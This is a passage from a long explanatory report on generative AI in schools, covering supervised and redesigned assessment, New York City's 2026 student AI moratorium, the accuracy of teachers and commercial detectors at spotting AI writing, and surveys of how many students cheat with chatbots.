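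In the simplest version of supervised assessment, the teacher sets a question and students answer it in the lesson, on paper or on computers without access to chatbots. In an oral exam, the student explains or defends an idea while the teacher asks follow-up questions, which are hard to answer with a memorized chatbot essay. A teacher can also let students research and draft at home, then ask them about the result in class. DeJager recommends choosing the format by what the teacher wants to know. A teacher assessing fluent writing may need to see students write, while one assessing reading comprehension may need to have them explain or apply what they have read.

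The University of Sydney has organized all its assessment on this basis. Danny Liu and Adam Bridgeman set out its "two-lane" approach in 2023. The first lane is for assessments that certify what students have learned, such as exams, oral exams and practical tests. Students complete these in person under supervision, and the university controls whether they may use AI. The second lane is for assessments that help students learn. Students do these unsupervised and may use AI, because the university couldn't reliably enforce a ban. Teachers show them how to use it well.

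The two lanes separate practice from the certification of learning. An essay written at home has usually been both practice and part of the final grade, and the grade makes cheating worthwhile. If only supervised work counts as certification, a teacher can read the home essay to see what the student needs to work on next. Sydney needs to supervise only enough tasks across a degree to be confident that graduates have the required skills.

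*Could ChatGPT get an engineering degree?*, a study of how vulnerable university courses are to AI, gives similar advice. It says courses aimed mainly at memorizing facts should perhaps return to traditional in-person exams, because AI models do well on such material. Where supervision isn't possible, it recommends assessments that assume students will use AI.

Oral exams and in-class writing take considerable time, especially in schools. A high school teacher with five classes of 28 students would need more than 23 hours to give all 140 a ten-minute oral exam. That is between five and six 50-minute lessons per class, and the other 27 students need something to do while the teacher listens to one. Written work takes less time because everyone does it at once. Still, six essays a year, at two lessons each, would take 12 of roughly 180 lessons, or about 7% of the year, from discussion, reading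 or new material.

Supervision also limits what a teacher can assess. Few students can research a question, abandon a first argument and rewrite the piece within 100 minutes, so a school that graded only supervised work would have trouble rewarding those skills. Timed handwriting is hard for students with certain disabilities, and an oral exam can make a shy student, or one still learning English, seem to know less than they do. Schools can offer extra time or a keyboard, but these arrangements require staff and space. Students taking courses online may have no supervised room to go to.

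Another difficulty is that supervised exams reveal lost learning but don't necessarily prevent it. In Bastani and colleagues' experiment, the Turkish students sat a graded, closed-book exam immediately after practicing, four times in one semester, and many of those with GPT Base still asked it for answers. They had good reason to practice properly but apparently didn't realize that they weren't. A school that supervised its exams and ignored homework could end up with honest grades that were lower than they should be.

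Tench and colleagues could accept much of this proposal. In-class writing would again let teachers see how students write, which addresses their complaint that teachers are losing sight of students. They could fairly add that students will still take their questions to a chatbot at home, and that the reason for supervision affects how students experience it. A teacher can present handwritten work as a way to catch cheats or to get to know the class. Brookings encourages parents to consider the second reading, advising them that teachers who start requiring drafts, handwritten work or explanations may be trying to understand what students actually know, as well as showing concern about academic integrity.

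### Redesigned assignments

Other educators think that if a chatbot can easily complete an assignment, the assignment is at fault. Nielsen (2026), in *Stop Trying to Detect AI. Start Creating Better Assignments*, argues that worksheets, book reports and generic essays were a problem before generative AI, which made their weaknesses harder to ignore. She wants teachers to ask why they set such work and how students might use AI to support their thinking.

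Nielsen recommends the educator Michael Hernandez's Cheat Vulnerability Index, a tool that scores an assignment from 1 (vulnerable to cheating) to 10 (resistant). The accompanying report considers, among other things, whether the assignment calls for originality and evidence, has a personal or local connection, and has a real audience. A teacher who usually asks for a paragraph on the theme of a short story might instead ask students to interview a relative about a similar experience, compare the two accounts and present the comparison in class. A chatbot could still help with the wording, but it wouldn't have the relative's story.

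Redesign can also mean stating how much AI each task allows, which is the purpose of the Artificial Intelligence Assessment Scale that DeJager describes. A teacher may allow no AI on one assignment, to see students' independent writing. On another, students may brainstorm with AI but must hand in original notes and a final reflection. On a third, the teacher gives them an AI-generated answer and asks what is accurate, incomplete or misleading in it. Clear rules of this kind would remove some accidental cheating, and many schools may lack them. Among the school staff DeJager surveyed, only 33% in Wisconsin and 29% elsewhere in the country said their district had a formal AI policy, though his samples weren't nationally representative.

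This approach is appealing because it changes students' motives. William Liang, a high school student quoted in the National Education Policy Center article, says that "the incentive system for students is to just get points." A student who sees an assignment only as a source of points will look for the easiest way to get them, and a penalty makes that way riskier without making the work seem more worthwhile. But a student who cares about an assignment, such as an interview with a grandparent, may not want AI to do it.

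But students can also fake personal work. A chatbot can invent a grandparent and quotations to go with them, and a teacher who suspects this is in a worse position than one who doubts a paragraph about a novel, because questioning a family story is more hurtful. A high score on an index like Hernandez's is a judgment about an assignment's features. Only a trial with real students would show how often they cheat on it, and the result could change as chatbots improve.

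Some easily automated assignments are also necessary. The practice problems in the Turkish experiment were ordinary math exercises that a chatbot can solve in seconds, but students needed to work through them to pass the exam. A child learning to write a clear paragraph has to write many plain ones. Teachers can't replace all of this practice with projects on local history.

For practice of this kind, redesigning the AI may work better. GPT Tutor prevented the exam loss by withholding answers, although students who used it did no better than those with textbooks. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports more encouraging immediate results from guided AI tutoring in a trial in British classrooms that used the online math platform Eedi. Its researchers caution that the trial offers only a partial view of longer-term learning. A student who finds a guided tutor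 slow can also open an ordinary chatbot in another window, which staff in the Turkish classrooms were there to prevent.

Of the four approaches, this one is closest to the Harvard report's own outlook. Tench and colleagues want teachers to have more agency, and a teacher needs time and permission to rewrite a course. They could therefore reply that a district can't simply order its teachers to set better assignments, particularly if it has already decided for them how much AI to use. They could add that students are unlikely to value a redesigned task unless someone talks to them about its purpose. Supporters of redesign can accept both points and still argue that the conversation will go better once the assignment is worth doing.

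### Restriction

On September 2, 2026, New York City announced a one-year moratorium on student use of generative AI in its public schools, from the city's program for two-year-olds through eighth grade. The moratorium affects nearly 600,000 children, about two-thirds of the system's students, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). Los Angeles adopted restrictions at about the same time, so the country's two largest school districts were both limiting students' use of AI, Klein (2026) reported in *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?* The Los Angeles moratorium surprised members of the district's school board, one of whom told a committee meeting that it "didn't really come from the board," Education Week reported.

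New York's rules vary by age and purpose:

| Group | Rule for the 2026–27 school year |
|---|---|
| Students through eighth grade | No software with student-facing generative AI |
| All high school students | Two 45-minute lessons on AI, covering how it works, its risks and appropriate use |
| Up to 50,000 high school students | Supervised use of one of five approved tools, for at most 45 minutes a week |
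| Students in career programs | Supervised use of the AI tools their field requires |
| Students with disabilities and English learners | Continued access to assistive technology and other necessary tools |
| Teachers | AI permitted for planning and administrative tasks, but not for grading |

The city also banned companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, in every grade. None of the five high school tools is a general chatbot. One of them, a math program called Edia, gives step-by-step coaching and prompts students to explain their reasoning. Students may use it only in class, not for homework. The city is also disabling the AI features of more than 38 programs that schools previously allowed.

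City leaders justified the policy mainly by how children learn. According to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels* (2026), schools chancellor Kamar Samuels said that children learn by getting hard problems wrong and trying again, and that no chatbot can replicate this "productive struggle." Mayor Zohran Mamdani compared AI to a stove, which a six-year-old is too young to use safely but a 16-year-old can learn to handle. He said the only studies he had seen showing that AI benefits elementary and middle school students were sponsored by companies that stand to profit.

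The Stanford review found no strong study of student-facing AI in American schools, which partly supports the mayor's caution. But it also means that nobody has shown harm to American elementary students. The clearest evidence of harm comes from students in ninth grade and above, whom the moratorium doesn't cover, and the ALEKS records showed no change among fifth graders. The case for protecting younger children rests on the reasonable but untested idea that they have more to lose, because they are still learning the basic skills they would need to check a chatbot's answer or improve on it.

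New York's distinction between chatbots and guided tools has somewhat better support. It matches the difference between GPT Base and GPT Tutor. In an Education Week (2026) interview, a specialist similarly warned about "wide AI use," meaning open-ended conversations with chatbots or AI companions. The specialist said ordinary students who aren't especially motivated often use these to shortcut their homework.

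The moratorium leaves a gap in preventing cheating because it governs only the software that schools use, so a seventh grader with a phone can still ask a chatbot for an essay at home. State senator Jabari Brisport, a former middle school math teacher, recalled at the announcement that the app Photomath had caused this problem years before ChatGPT. Students photographed a math problem and got the answer and steps to copy, while teachers received no guidance. New York's schools would have to combine the restriction with supervised work or give homework less weight in grades to close the gap.

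In the interview with Stanford Graduate School of Education about districts that had dropped earlier bans, the researcher Victor Lee argued that schools should address the deeper reasons students cheat and teach them to think critically about AI. New York has adopted part of that advice for high school students. CoSN's *Beyond Cheatbots*, which describes researchers' work with 12 high school students and 16 writing teachers, raises the concern that inequality would grow if schools with few resources concentrated on bans and punishment while richer schools trained their staff and taught students to use AI well. A citywide rule treats all of New York's public schools alike, but it doesn't apply to private schools or wealthy suburbs.

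Tench and colleagues could object that a ban makes every use of AI something to hide. A sixth grader who asks a chatbot at home to explain fractions has broken no school rule, but may not feel able to mention it to a teacher whose school has just removed AI from the classroom. The teacher then misses a chance to learn that the child was confused. But two of New York's rules might ease the suspicions that Tench and colleagues describe. Teachers can't use AI for grading, according to *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*, so students have less reason to wonder whether a person read their work. And if younger students do more of their writing and problem-solving in class, their teachers will see more of it happen.

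New York will have difficulty telling whether any of this works. A coalition of students, parents, educators and experts is due to recommend future policy in April 2027, before the school year ends, and the school system describes its evaluation of the high school pilots as limited. The moratorium covers every public school student through eighth grade, so the city has no similar group of its own students without the restriction for comparison. Researchers could compare the city's test scores with those of other cities, but New York introduced screen time limits in the same year, so it would be hard to attribute a change in scores to the AI rules.

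## Whether teachers or software can tell who used AI

Much of the harm that Tench and colleagues describe depends on teachers being unable to reliably tell a student's own work from a chatbot's. If they could, honest students could do their best writing without fear of suspicion, and a few cheats would give a teacher no reason to doubt the rest of the class.

The false positive rate of a reader or detector is the share of human-written texts mistaken for AI-written ones, and the false negative rate is the share of AI-written texts mistaken for human-written ones. Neither rate is very informative on its own, because a teacher who suspects every essay has no false negatives and one who suspects none has no false positives.

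### Teachers' judgment

The best-known experiment on teachers dates from the first year of ChatGPT. Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues (2024), in *Do teachers spot AI?*, gave 89 trainee teachers in Germany four short essays each, two by students and two by ChatGPT. They then repeated the test with 200 experienced, English-speaking teachers, mostly from Britain and North America. The student essays were by 11th graders in Germany and Switzerland writing in English as a foreign language. The researchers had ChatGPT write essays that matched the quality of both the weak and the strong student essays.

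| Group and type of essay | Student essays wrongly judged AI-written | AI essays correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| Trainee teachers, all essays | 46.3% | 45.1% |
| Experienced teachers, all essays | 27.0% | 37.8% |
| Experienced teachers, weak essays | 17.0% | 11.0% |
| Experienced teachers, strong essays | 37.0% | 64.5% |

The trainees were right about half the time, no better than chance, though their average confidence was about 77%. The experienced teachers were right 55% of the time, and their average confidence was about 80%. They did better with strong essays but took nearly all the weak ones for student work, apparently because they didn't know that a chatbot can write badly when asked to.

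The results for strong essays matter most for the Harvard report because some students hold back for fear that writing well will draw suspicion, and these results measure that risk. Experienced teachers suspected 37% of the good student essays and 17% of the weak ones, so writing well raised a student's chance of suspicion by 20 percentage points. In the earlier invented example, holding back became the better choice once strong writing raised the chance of an accusation by more than 2 points. A 20-point rise in suspicion would raise the chance of an accusation by 2 points if one suspicion in ten led to an accusation.

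The experiment probably overstates how often teachers suspect honest work. The researchers told the participants that some of the essays came from AI, which invited suspicion, and the participants had never met the students. A teacher who has read a student's work all year can compare a new essay with it, unless the student has been holding back. The experienced teachers also saw only two different AI essays between them, so a quirk in either could have affected the results. Still, later research hasn't found teachers to be much more accurate. TESOL's *(How) Can I Tell If ChatGPT Wrote My Students’ Assignments?*, an article for language teachers, puts their accuracy at about 70% at best across several studies. It also reports that teachers tend to take mistakes as a sign that a student wrote the essay, which works against students who make few.

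Teachers who aren't warned about AI-written work may miss most of it. Peter Scarfe and others at the University of Reading in England submitted basic AI-generated work under the names of invented students, without telling the staff who marked it. EdTech Chronicle, a trade site that favors AI detectors, reports that 94% of it went undetected. Markers who suspect so little will also accuse few honest students, but the result doesn't support the belief that teachers can recognize AI writing by instinct.

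### Readers who know AI writing well

Some people are very good at recognizing AI writing. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid freelancers to read nonfiction articles, half from American newspapers and magazines and half generated by AI on the same topics. Four readers who didn't use AI, or used it only for tasks other than writing, identified 57% of the AI articles but also wrongly suspected about 52% of the human ones. Five others, who often used AI for writing and editing, identified 93% of the AI articles and wrongly suspected 3% to 4% of the human ones. Across 300 articles, including some that the researchers had altered to avoid detection, the majority vote of those five was wrong only once.

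The inexperienced readers took any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of AI. The frequent users knew which particular words and phrases chatbots overuse, and noticed formulaic sentences and vaguely optimistic endings. They also knew that people make more grammatical errors than chatbots. Nobody had trained them or told them which answers were right.

This helps explain why the two experiments got different results. Fleckenstein's experienced teachers knew student writing, but in 2023 few people had read much AI writing. Russell's inexperienced readers did about as badly as the German trainees. The tasks also differed. A chatbot imitating a magazine article writes in its usual polished style, while Fleckenstein and colleagues asked for essays at set levels of quality, including a poor one. Russell's frequent AI users might do less well with a ninth grader's homework, but nobody has tested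 them on it.

Schools also can't easily copy the five-person vote that produced the near-perfect record, because a student usually has one teacher. Individually, the five varied a great deal. One wrongly suspected 30% of the human articles in one round. Another, who had done well until then, identified only 17% of the articles from a newer AI model, while the others caught most of them.

Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, asked five admissions officers at an American public policy school to read up to 100 applicants' essays each and rate how likely AI was to have written them. The researchers didn't know who had really written the essays, so they measured how well the ratings agreed with the verdicts of a detector, GPTZero. Given one essay that GPTZero labelled as AI and one it labelled as human, an officer would find the first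 more suspicious about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. One of the five officers gave almost every essay the same rating.

The officers also gave lower marks for quality to essays they suspected, even after the researchers allowed for differences in the writing and in GPTZero's results. The effect was modest, about a tenth of a point on a six-point scale for each step up in suspicion. But it suggests that a student can lose marks because a reader suspects AI use, without being accused or having a chance to respond.

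### What a detector measures

Some detectors measure how predictable a text is. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and chatbots mostly choose words that get a high probability. People use improbable words more often and spread them less evenly through a text. GPTZero relies on both how improbable the words are and how much that varies through the text, according to Epoch AI, a research organization that tested three commercial detectors in 2026.

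DetectGPT, an academic method, applies the idea in a way that is easy to follow. As Gehring and Paaßen (2025), in *Assessing LLM Text Detection in Educational Contexts*, describe it, the software makes many slightly reworded copies of a text and calculates

score = log p(text) − average log p(reworded copies)

where p is the probability that a language model assigns to the wording. A chatbot's text is already close to the most probable wording, so nearly any change makes it less likely and the score is clearly positive. Rewording a person's text can move the probability either way, so the changes roughly cancel out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot's paragraph has a log probability of −200 and its reworded copies average −215. The score is 15. If a student's paragraph has −230 and its copies average −229, the score is −1.

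Other detectors, such as Pangram and Originality.ai, are models trained on many texts labeled as human or AI. Pangram's developers also search for human texts that the software mistakes for AI and train it further on those to push false positives toward zero.

Teachers and software both judge how closely a text resembles AI writing. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) separates that resemblance from how the text was produced and from whether a particular person wrote it under particular conditions. A school that wants to punish someone needs to know both of the latter, and has to infer them from the resemblance.

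The percentage a detector displays can also be misleading. Schnell asks whether "98% AI-generated" means the probability that AI wrote the essay, the probability that the student used AI at some point, or the share of the text that resembles AI writing. The answer depends on the product. According to the Reuters Institute, a center for the study of journalism at Oxford, GPTZero estimates the probability that a text is human, AI-written or mixed, while Pangram's percentage is the proportion of the text it classifies as AI-generated or AI-assisted. A teacher who mistakes one kind of number for the other could seriously misjudge a student.

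### Why detectors have a bad name

Many warnings about detectors are based on tests from 2023. Debora Weber-Wulff and colleagues compared 14 tools that year. According to DeJager's summary, the worst false positive rate was 50%, and at least one tool missed every AI-written text. Overall, about 20% of AI-written texts passed as human, and that share rose to 52% after people edited the texts.

In the same year, Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for the TOEFL, an English test. On average, the detectors flagged 61.3% of the essays as AI-written. Schnell adds that at least one detector flagged 89 of the 91, and that all seven flagged the same 18. The rate was probably this high because people writing in a second language use a smaller range of words, which makes their sentences more predictable. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich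 the essays' vocabulary, the average false positive rate fell to 11.6%.

These findings describe products that companies have since replaced, and the bias against non-native writers seems to have shrunk in at least some detectors. Turnitin responded that its detector showed a significant gap only for texts under 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). Isley and colleagues had better evidence, because their records included real essays written before ChatGPT's release. They found no higher false positive rate among applicants who had taken an English test. But those applicants wrote well enough to apply to a competitive master's program in English, and a tenth grader who arrived in the country last year may write very differently.

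The improvement does not extend to every product. *Style as a Confound* (2026) compares detectors on 135,389 academic documents, each before and after professional editing. False positive rates on the same human-written texts varied widely between detectors, and editing raised the scores from some detectors and lowered them from others. The evidence that readers and software mistake autistic students' style for AI is so far only anecdotal.

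### The newest tests

The leading commercial detectors now rarely flag text that a person wrote without AI. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested four detectors on 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and on AI versions of the same passages. At a cutoff of 0.5 on each detector's scale from 0 to 1, Pangram flagged none of the human passages, Originality.ai flagged 0.1%, and GPTZero flagged 0.7%. A free detector based on the older RoBERTa model flagged 95%. Pangram and GPTZero each missed less than 3% of the AI passages from each of four AI models. Originality.ai missed up to 37%, depending on the model.

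Epoch AI repeated the exercise in June 2026 with newer AI models and 495 human passages by 99 established writers. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the human passages. Originality.ai flagged 19, or 4%, including 10% of the fiction. All three caught at least 99% of the AI passages that came from a simple request, but missed 10% to 18% of those that imitated a particular author.

A detector can get a perfect score on 495 passages and still make mistakes on others. If its actual false positive rate were 0.6%, or about one in 165, it would have roughly a 5% chance of getting through that many without an error. Pangram's *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* gives its rate on academic essays as 0.004%, or one in 25,000, compared with the 0.51% that Turnitin reports for itself. Isley and colleagues found that Pangram flagged about 0.1% of the admissions essays from two of the three years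 before ChatGPT spread, which is still very low but many times the company's figure.

Teachers using the same software can falsely accuse very different numbers of students, depending on how they treat uncertain verdicts. GPTZero and Pangram can both label a text "mixed," meaning partly human and partly AI. GPTZero wrongly gave its most confident AI verdict to 0.1% to 0.3% of the pre-ChatGPT essays, depending on the year. When Isley and colleagues also counted mixed and less confident verdicts, the error rate rose to between 1.0% and 1.6%. Counting mixed verdicts raised Pangram's error rate to between 1.4% and 2.8%.

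Text that a student wrote and AI then polished is much harder to classify. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, took 642 abstracts of scholarly articles and asked an AI model to improve the prose. Pangram flagged 64% of the polished abstracts from 2013 to 2015 and 80% of those from 2023 to 2025. GPTZero flagged 38% of the older group and 49% of the newer one. Neither flagged any of the older abstracts in their original form, so the AI's edits triggered the flags.

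Karr and colleagues treat this polishing as a stand-in for the AI help that many guidelines allow. That may be too generous, because their instructions asked for a rewrite, which goes well beyond fixing grammar. A teacher who bans AI rewriting might consider the flags correct, but a detector can't distinguish a student who had AI rewrite their work from one who had AI write the whole piece. Karr and colleagues also found that software made to disguise AI text cut the share of AI rewrites flagged to below 4%. Jabarian and Imas, using a different disguising tool, found that Pangram still caught nearly all the longer passages. How well detection withstands deliberate evasion evidently depends on which detector and which disguising tool are used.

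Gehring and Paaßen come closest to testing real schoolwork. Their collection of 916 human essays includes 75 by American students in grades 6 to 12, and they had AI models change some of the human essays, from small corrections to complete rewrites. One detector scored 0.94, on the scale used for the admissions officers, when only untouched essays counted as human. The score fell to 0.77 when corrected essays also counted as human, and to 0.71 when rewritten ones did. Gehring and Paaßen concluded that false positives were too frequent for schools to use the software. However, they mostly tested free academic detectors and ran GPTZero only on a small sample.

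The table compares what these tests cover.

| Test | Human writing | School essays | Human text edited by AI | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | News, blogs, reviews, novels, résumés | No | No | GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Epoch AI | Blogs, fiction and science by established writers | No | No | Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Isley and colleagues | Graduate admissions essays | No | No | Unknown, because applicants chose them |
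| Karr and colleagues | Scholarly abstracts | No | Yes | Gemini 3 Flash |
| Gehring and Paaßen | Student essays, including 75 from US grades 6 to 12 | Yes | Yes | GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 |

None of these tests combines school essays, AI-edited text and recent models, and AI companies have released newer models since Epoch AI's test. The low false positive rates come from passages of a few hundred words, written by adults who were mostly skilled writers. Many school answers are shorter, and Jabarian and Imas found more errors on short passages. On product reviews under 50 words, for instance, GPTZero wrongly flagged 3% and Pangram 2%.

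### What a low error rate means in a classroom

If few students cheat, most of the essays flagged by even an accurate detector can be false positives. Suppose 5 of 100 essays are AI-written and a detector catches 80% of them, or 4. If its false positive rate is 10%, it also flags 9 or 10 of the 95 human-written essays, so about 4 of its 14 flags are right. If the rate is 1%, it flags about one human-written essay, so about 4 of its 5 flags are right.

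The general formula is

share of flags that are right = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

where *b* is the base rate, meaning the share of all essays that are AI-written, *d* is the share of AI essays the detector catches, and *f* is its false positive rate. The table keeps *d* at 80% and varies the other two.

| AI-written share of essays | Flags that are right if *f* = 10% | If *f* = 1% | If *f* = 0.1% |
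|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 45% | 89% |
| 5% | 30% | 81% | 98% |
| 20% | 67% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 50% | 89% | 99% | 99.9% |

A flag is therefore weaker evidence of cheating in a class where almost nobody cheats than in one where half the students do, even when the same software gives the same score. The teacher usually doesn't know what share of the class cheats, and may be relying on the detector to find out.

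A student's risk also builds up over time. Someone who hands in 40 honest essays during high school, to teachers who check all of them with a false positive rate of 1%, has a chance of at least one false flag of

1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 33%

or about one in three, if the errors are independent. At a rate of 0.1%, the chance is about 4%. In a school of 1,000 students who each write 40 essays, a 1% rate would produce 400 false flags and a 0.1% rate would produce 40.

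A detector might keep flagging the same students because of their style, in which case its errors wouldn't be independent. The admissions records allow a rough check, because each applicant submitted at least five essays. In 2022, Pangram wrongly labeled 2.8% of essays as AI or mixed. If those errors had been independent, about 13% of applicants would have had at least one essay wrongly labeled, and 11.9% did. The errors were therefore somewhat concentrated, but most of the risk was spread across applicants. When errors are concentrated, fewer students are falsely flagged, but some are flagged several times, and a teacher could easily mistake the repeated flags for confirmation that the student used AI.

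Human judgment does much worse by the same arithmetic. If 5 essays in 100 were AI-written, teachers who performed like Fleckenstein's experienced group would suspect about 28 essays, 2 of which would be AI-written. A reader as good as Russell's frequent AI users would suspect about 8, of which 4 or 5 would be AI-written. In a school with a good detector, a teacher's confident hunch may be a greater risk to an honest student than the software.

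Checking only the essays that already seem suspicious can help if the teacher and the software make unrelated mistakes. With a 1% false positive rate, the detector would then wrongly flag about 0.3 essays per 100 instead of about 1, but three of the five AI essays would go unchecked because the teacher didn't suspect them. Polished prose may also mislead both the teacher and the software, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than it appears. Running an essay through several detectors has the same limitation, as shown by the 18 TOEFL essays that all seven flagged.

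Detectors are better suited to measuring how common AI writing is. If a school knows the two error rates, it can estimate the base rate without accusing anyone:

b = (share of essays flagged − f) / (d − f)

If a detector catches 80% of AI essays, wrongly flags 1% of honest ones, and flags 4.95% of the school's essays in total, then an estimated 5% of the essays are AI essays. Alexios Mantzarlis, who co-founded a publication on digital deception and tested Pangram, told the Reuters Institute that Pangram was probably solid for this kind of large-scale use. But he was "extremely worried" about people using it to judge individual cases.

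### Accusations and draft history

A 2026 dispute among published writers illustrates his worry. In *The Problem with AI Detector Companies*, Requarth describes how three of them, Spencer, Blum and Saphier, were accused of using AI based on Pangram results. Taranto, a journalist who looked into the dispute, found the results inconsistent. Saphier's article came out as 100% AI-generated when he checked it, but a database that researchers had compiled using Pangram listed hers and Blum's as mixed and only Spencer's as AI.

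Spencer told Taranto that he didn't use AI, though he sent drafts to friends for comments. Blum said he used ChatGPT to check grammar but didn't paste its output into his drafts. Saphier said she had sometimes pasted in text that AI had edited, but had since stopped. If all three told the truth, the database gave its harshest label to Spencer, the only one who hadn't used AI. Russell, who also led the research behind the database, told Taranto that her team reports overall trends and does not accuse anyone.

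These adults had editors and an audience, yet little evidence beyond their own word. A student whose honest essay gets a 75% score from a detector, like the Advanced Placement student whose friend advised the Center for Digital Thriving, has less standing to argue. Such a student's best defense is evidence of how they wrote the essay. Karr and colleagues recommend that schools never rely on a detector alone, and that they consider drafts, revision histories, any AI use the student has disclosed, and the student's own explanation of the work.

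Many word processors save earlier versions of a document with the time of each change. If an essay grew over three evenings, with a paragraph that moved twice and an argument the student abandoned, the history is strong evidence that a person worked on it. If 900 finished words appeared at once, the teacher has reason to ask where they came from, though some students write in a notes app or on paper and copy the result across. A gradual history doesn't prove honesty either, since a student could type out a chatbot's essay by hand. Talking through the essay with the student helps in both cases, and a teacher can also compare it with the student's earlier work. The Reuters Institute warns that even after such checks, it will usually be impossible to know for sure.

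Draft history can reveal private information, such as when a student was awake, how slowly they write, and what they decided not to say. A student who deletes the most painful part of an essay about a parent's illness has good reason not to want a teacher to read that part. Software that records each keystroke, which some institutions have used to detect paid ghostwriting, collects far more data. Sending essays to an outside company also raises privacy concerns, and Karr and colleagues say schools must follow student privacy law before they upload confidential work to a detector.

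A school can limit that drawback by letting students keep their own histories and show the relevant part in a dispute, preferably in person so they can explain it. Requiring a full record with every essay would settle some disputes faster, but it would put honest students under constant surveillance to guard against an accusation most of them would never face. It would also disadvantage students who share a computer, write outside the approved program, or think best with a pen, because they would have less to show.

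## How much student AI use is cheating

Whether teachers' suspicion is reasonable depends partly on how many students cheat with AI, which is much harder to measure than how many use it. Al Rabanera, a teacher who appears in KRDO's *The end of homework?* (2026), tells each new class that he knows they use AI and won't pretend otherwise. National surveys suggest that more than half of a typical class does. But using AI includes asking a chatbot to explain a confusing instruction, which few teachers would punish.

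People easily confuse four numbers: how many students use AI for schoolwork, how many get answers from it, how many admit to cheating with it, and how many believe their classmates cheat. The numbers for overall use and for beliefs about classmates are the easiest to find, but neither measures cheating.

### What the main surveys asked

*How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of teenagers and their parents. *Teens in the AI Era* (2026), by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies children's use of technology, covers the same age group about seven months later. *More Students Use AI for Homework* (Schwartz and Diliberti, 2026) covers a much wider age range through RAND's American Youth Panel, with 1,214 respondents according to the government technology site MeriTalk SLG.

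| Survey | Who answered | When | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McClain and colleagues | 1,458 teens aged 13 to 17 | Sept.–Oct. 2025 | Have you used chatbots for help with schoolwork? | 54% yes |
| McClain and colleagues | Same teens, except those who were homeschooled or hadn't heard of chatbots | Sept.–Oct. 2025 | How often do students at your school use chatbots to cheat? | "Somewhat often" or more, from 59% of all teens |
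| Common Sense Media | 1,017 teens aged 13 to 17 | April–May 2026 | Do you use AI tools for schoolwork? | 70% yes |
| Common Sense Media | The 665 who used AI for schoolwork | April–May 2026 | In what ways do you use them? | 63% get answers |
| Schwartz and Diliberti | 1,214 students aged 12 to 29 | Dec. 2025 | Do you use AI for homework? | 62% yes |
| Schwartz and Diliberti | Same students | Dec. 2025 | Is getting homework answers from AI cheating? | 45% yes |

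Even the share of students who use AI ranges from 54% to 70% in these surveys, and the College Board had already put it at 84% of high school students in 2025. Some of the spread reflects real growth. RAND's figure for all students rose from 48% in May 2025 to 62% in December. Use rose from 30% to 46% among middle schoolers. Among high schoolers, it rose from 49% to either 60%, according to Prothero (2026) in *Students Are Worried That AI Will Hurt Their Critical Thinking Skills*, or 63%, according to the education news site K-12 Dive.

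The survey questions also differed. Pew asked about chatbots, while Common Sense Media asked about any AI tool, including writing assistants such as Grammarly. A student who used only Grammarly could therefore count as a user in the Common Sense Media survey but not in Pew's. Common Sense Media also counted use in class, where a teacher may have suggested it.

A change in survey wording can also exaggerate growth. *60% of American Teens Say AI Cheating Is Now ‘Normal’* (Small, 2026) reports that the share of teens using chatbots for homework doubled in a year. But the earlier figure, 26%, covered only ChatGPT, according to The Star's *More than half of teens use chatbots for schoolwork, survey finds* (2026), so it would have left out students who used only other chatbots in 2024.

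### Getting answers from AI

Common Sense Media let AI users pick as many kinds of use as applied to them. A quarter said they got an answer and used it as it was, 31% rewrote an answer to sound like themselves, and 35% fixed or improved one using what they knew. Altogether, 63% did at least one of these things. Those percentages leave out the 30% of teens who don't use AI for schoolwork, so the shares of all teens are smaller:

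0.70 × 63% ≈ 44% get answers from AI

0.70 × 25% ≈ 18% use an answer as it is

While 63% of the AI users said they used it to get direct answers, 77% said they used it in other ways, such as brainstorming or checking finished work. Because these figures add up to 140%, at least 40% of the users must have done both. It is difficult to sort students into cheats and honest users when the same student may copy a chemistry answer and also ask for feedback on an essay.

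The organization announced these results under the title *Teens Who Use AI for Schoolwork Are Handing Off Critical Thinking* (2026). The full report is more careful, calling the 63% figure concerning but adding that the data "does not support a simple story" in which teens usually want AI to do their work.

Hess thinks students mostly use AI to evade the rigors of learning. In the Fordham Institute survey he describes, 48% of students said they had AI solve math problems for them, 36% used it to summarize texts to avoid reading them, and 29% had it write first drafts. These shares are large, but none is a majority, and showing that students "mostly" use AI this way requires comparing these uses with their other uses. Common Sense Media made that comparison and found that getting help without direct answers was somewhat more common.

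The wording of the survey questions about math affects what the results mean. In the Pew survey, 43% of teens had used a chatbot to help solve a math problem, close to Fordham's 48%. But students could truthfully say yes to Pew's question whether they had asked for an explanation of each step or copied the result. Fordham's question describes something closer to copying.

Heavy use is less common than occasional use. McClain and colleagues found that 10% of teens did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help, while 45% did none of it that way. Heavy use was more common among poorer teens, at 20% in households earning under $30,000 a year compared with 7% in those earning $75,000 or more. A teacher who treated heavy use as a sign of cheating would suspect poorer students more often, without knowing whether they had broken any rule.

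### Admitting to cheating and believing that others do

Neither Pew nor Common Sense Media published a question asking teens whether they had cheated with AI. The Fordham survey comes closest, with 26% of its respondents saying they had used AI for help during quizzes or tests. Hess calls this cheating, and most teachers would surely agree, though some may have allowed AI on an open-book quiz. A student who did it once would also count the same as one who did it on every test.

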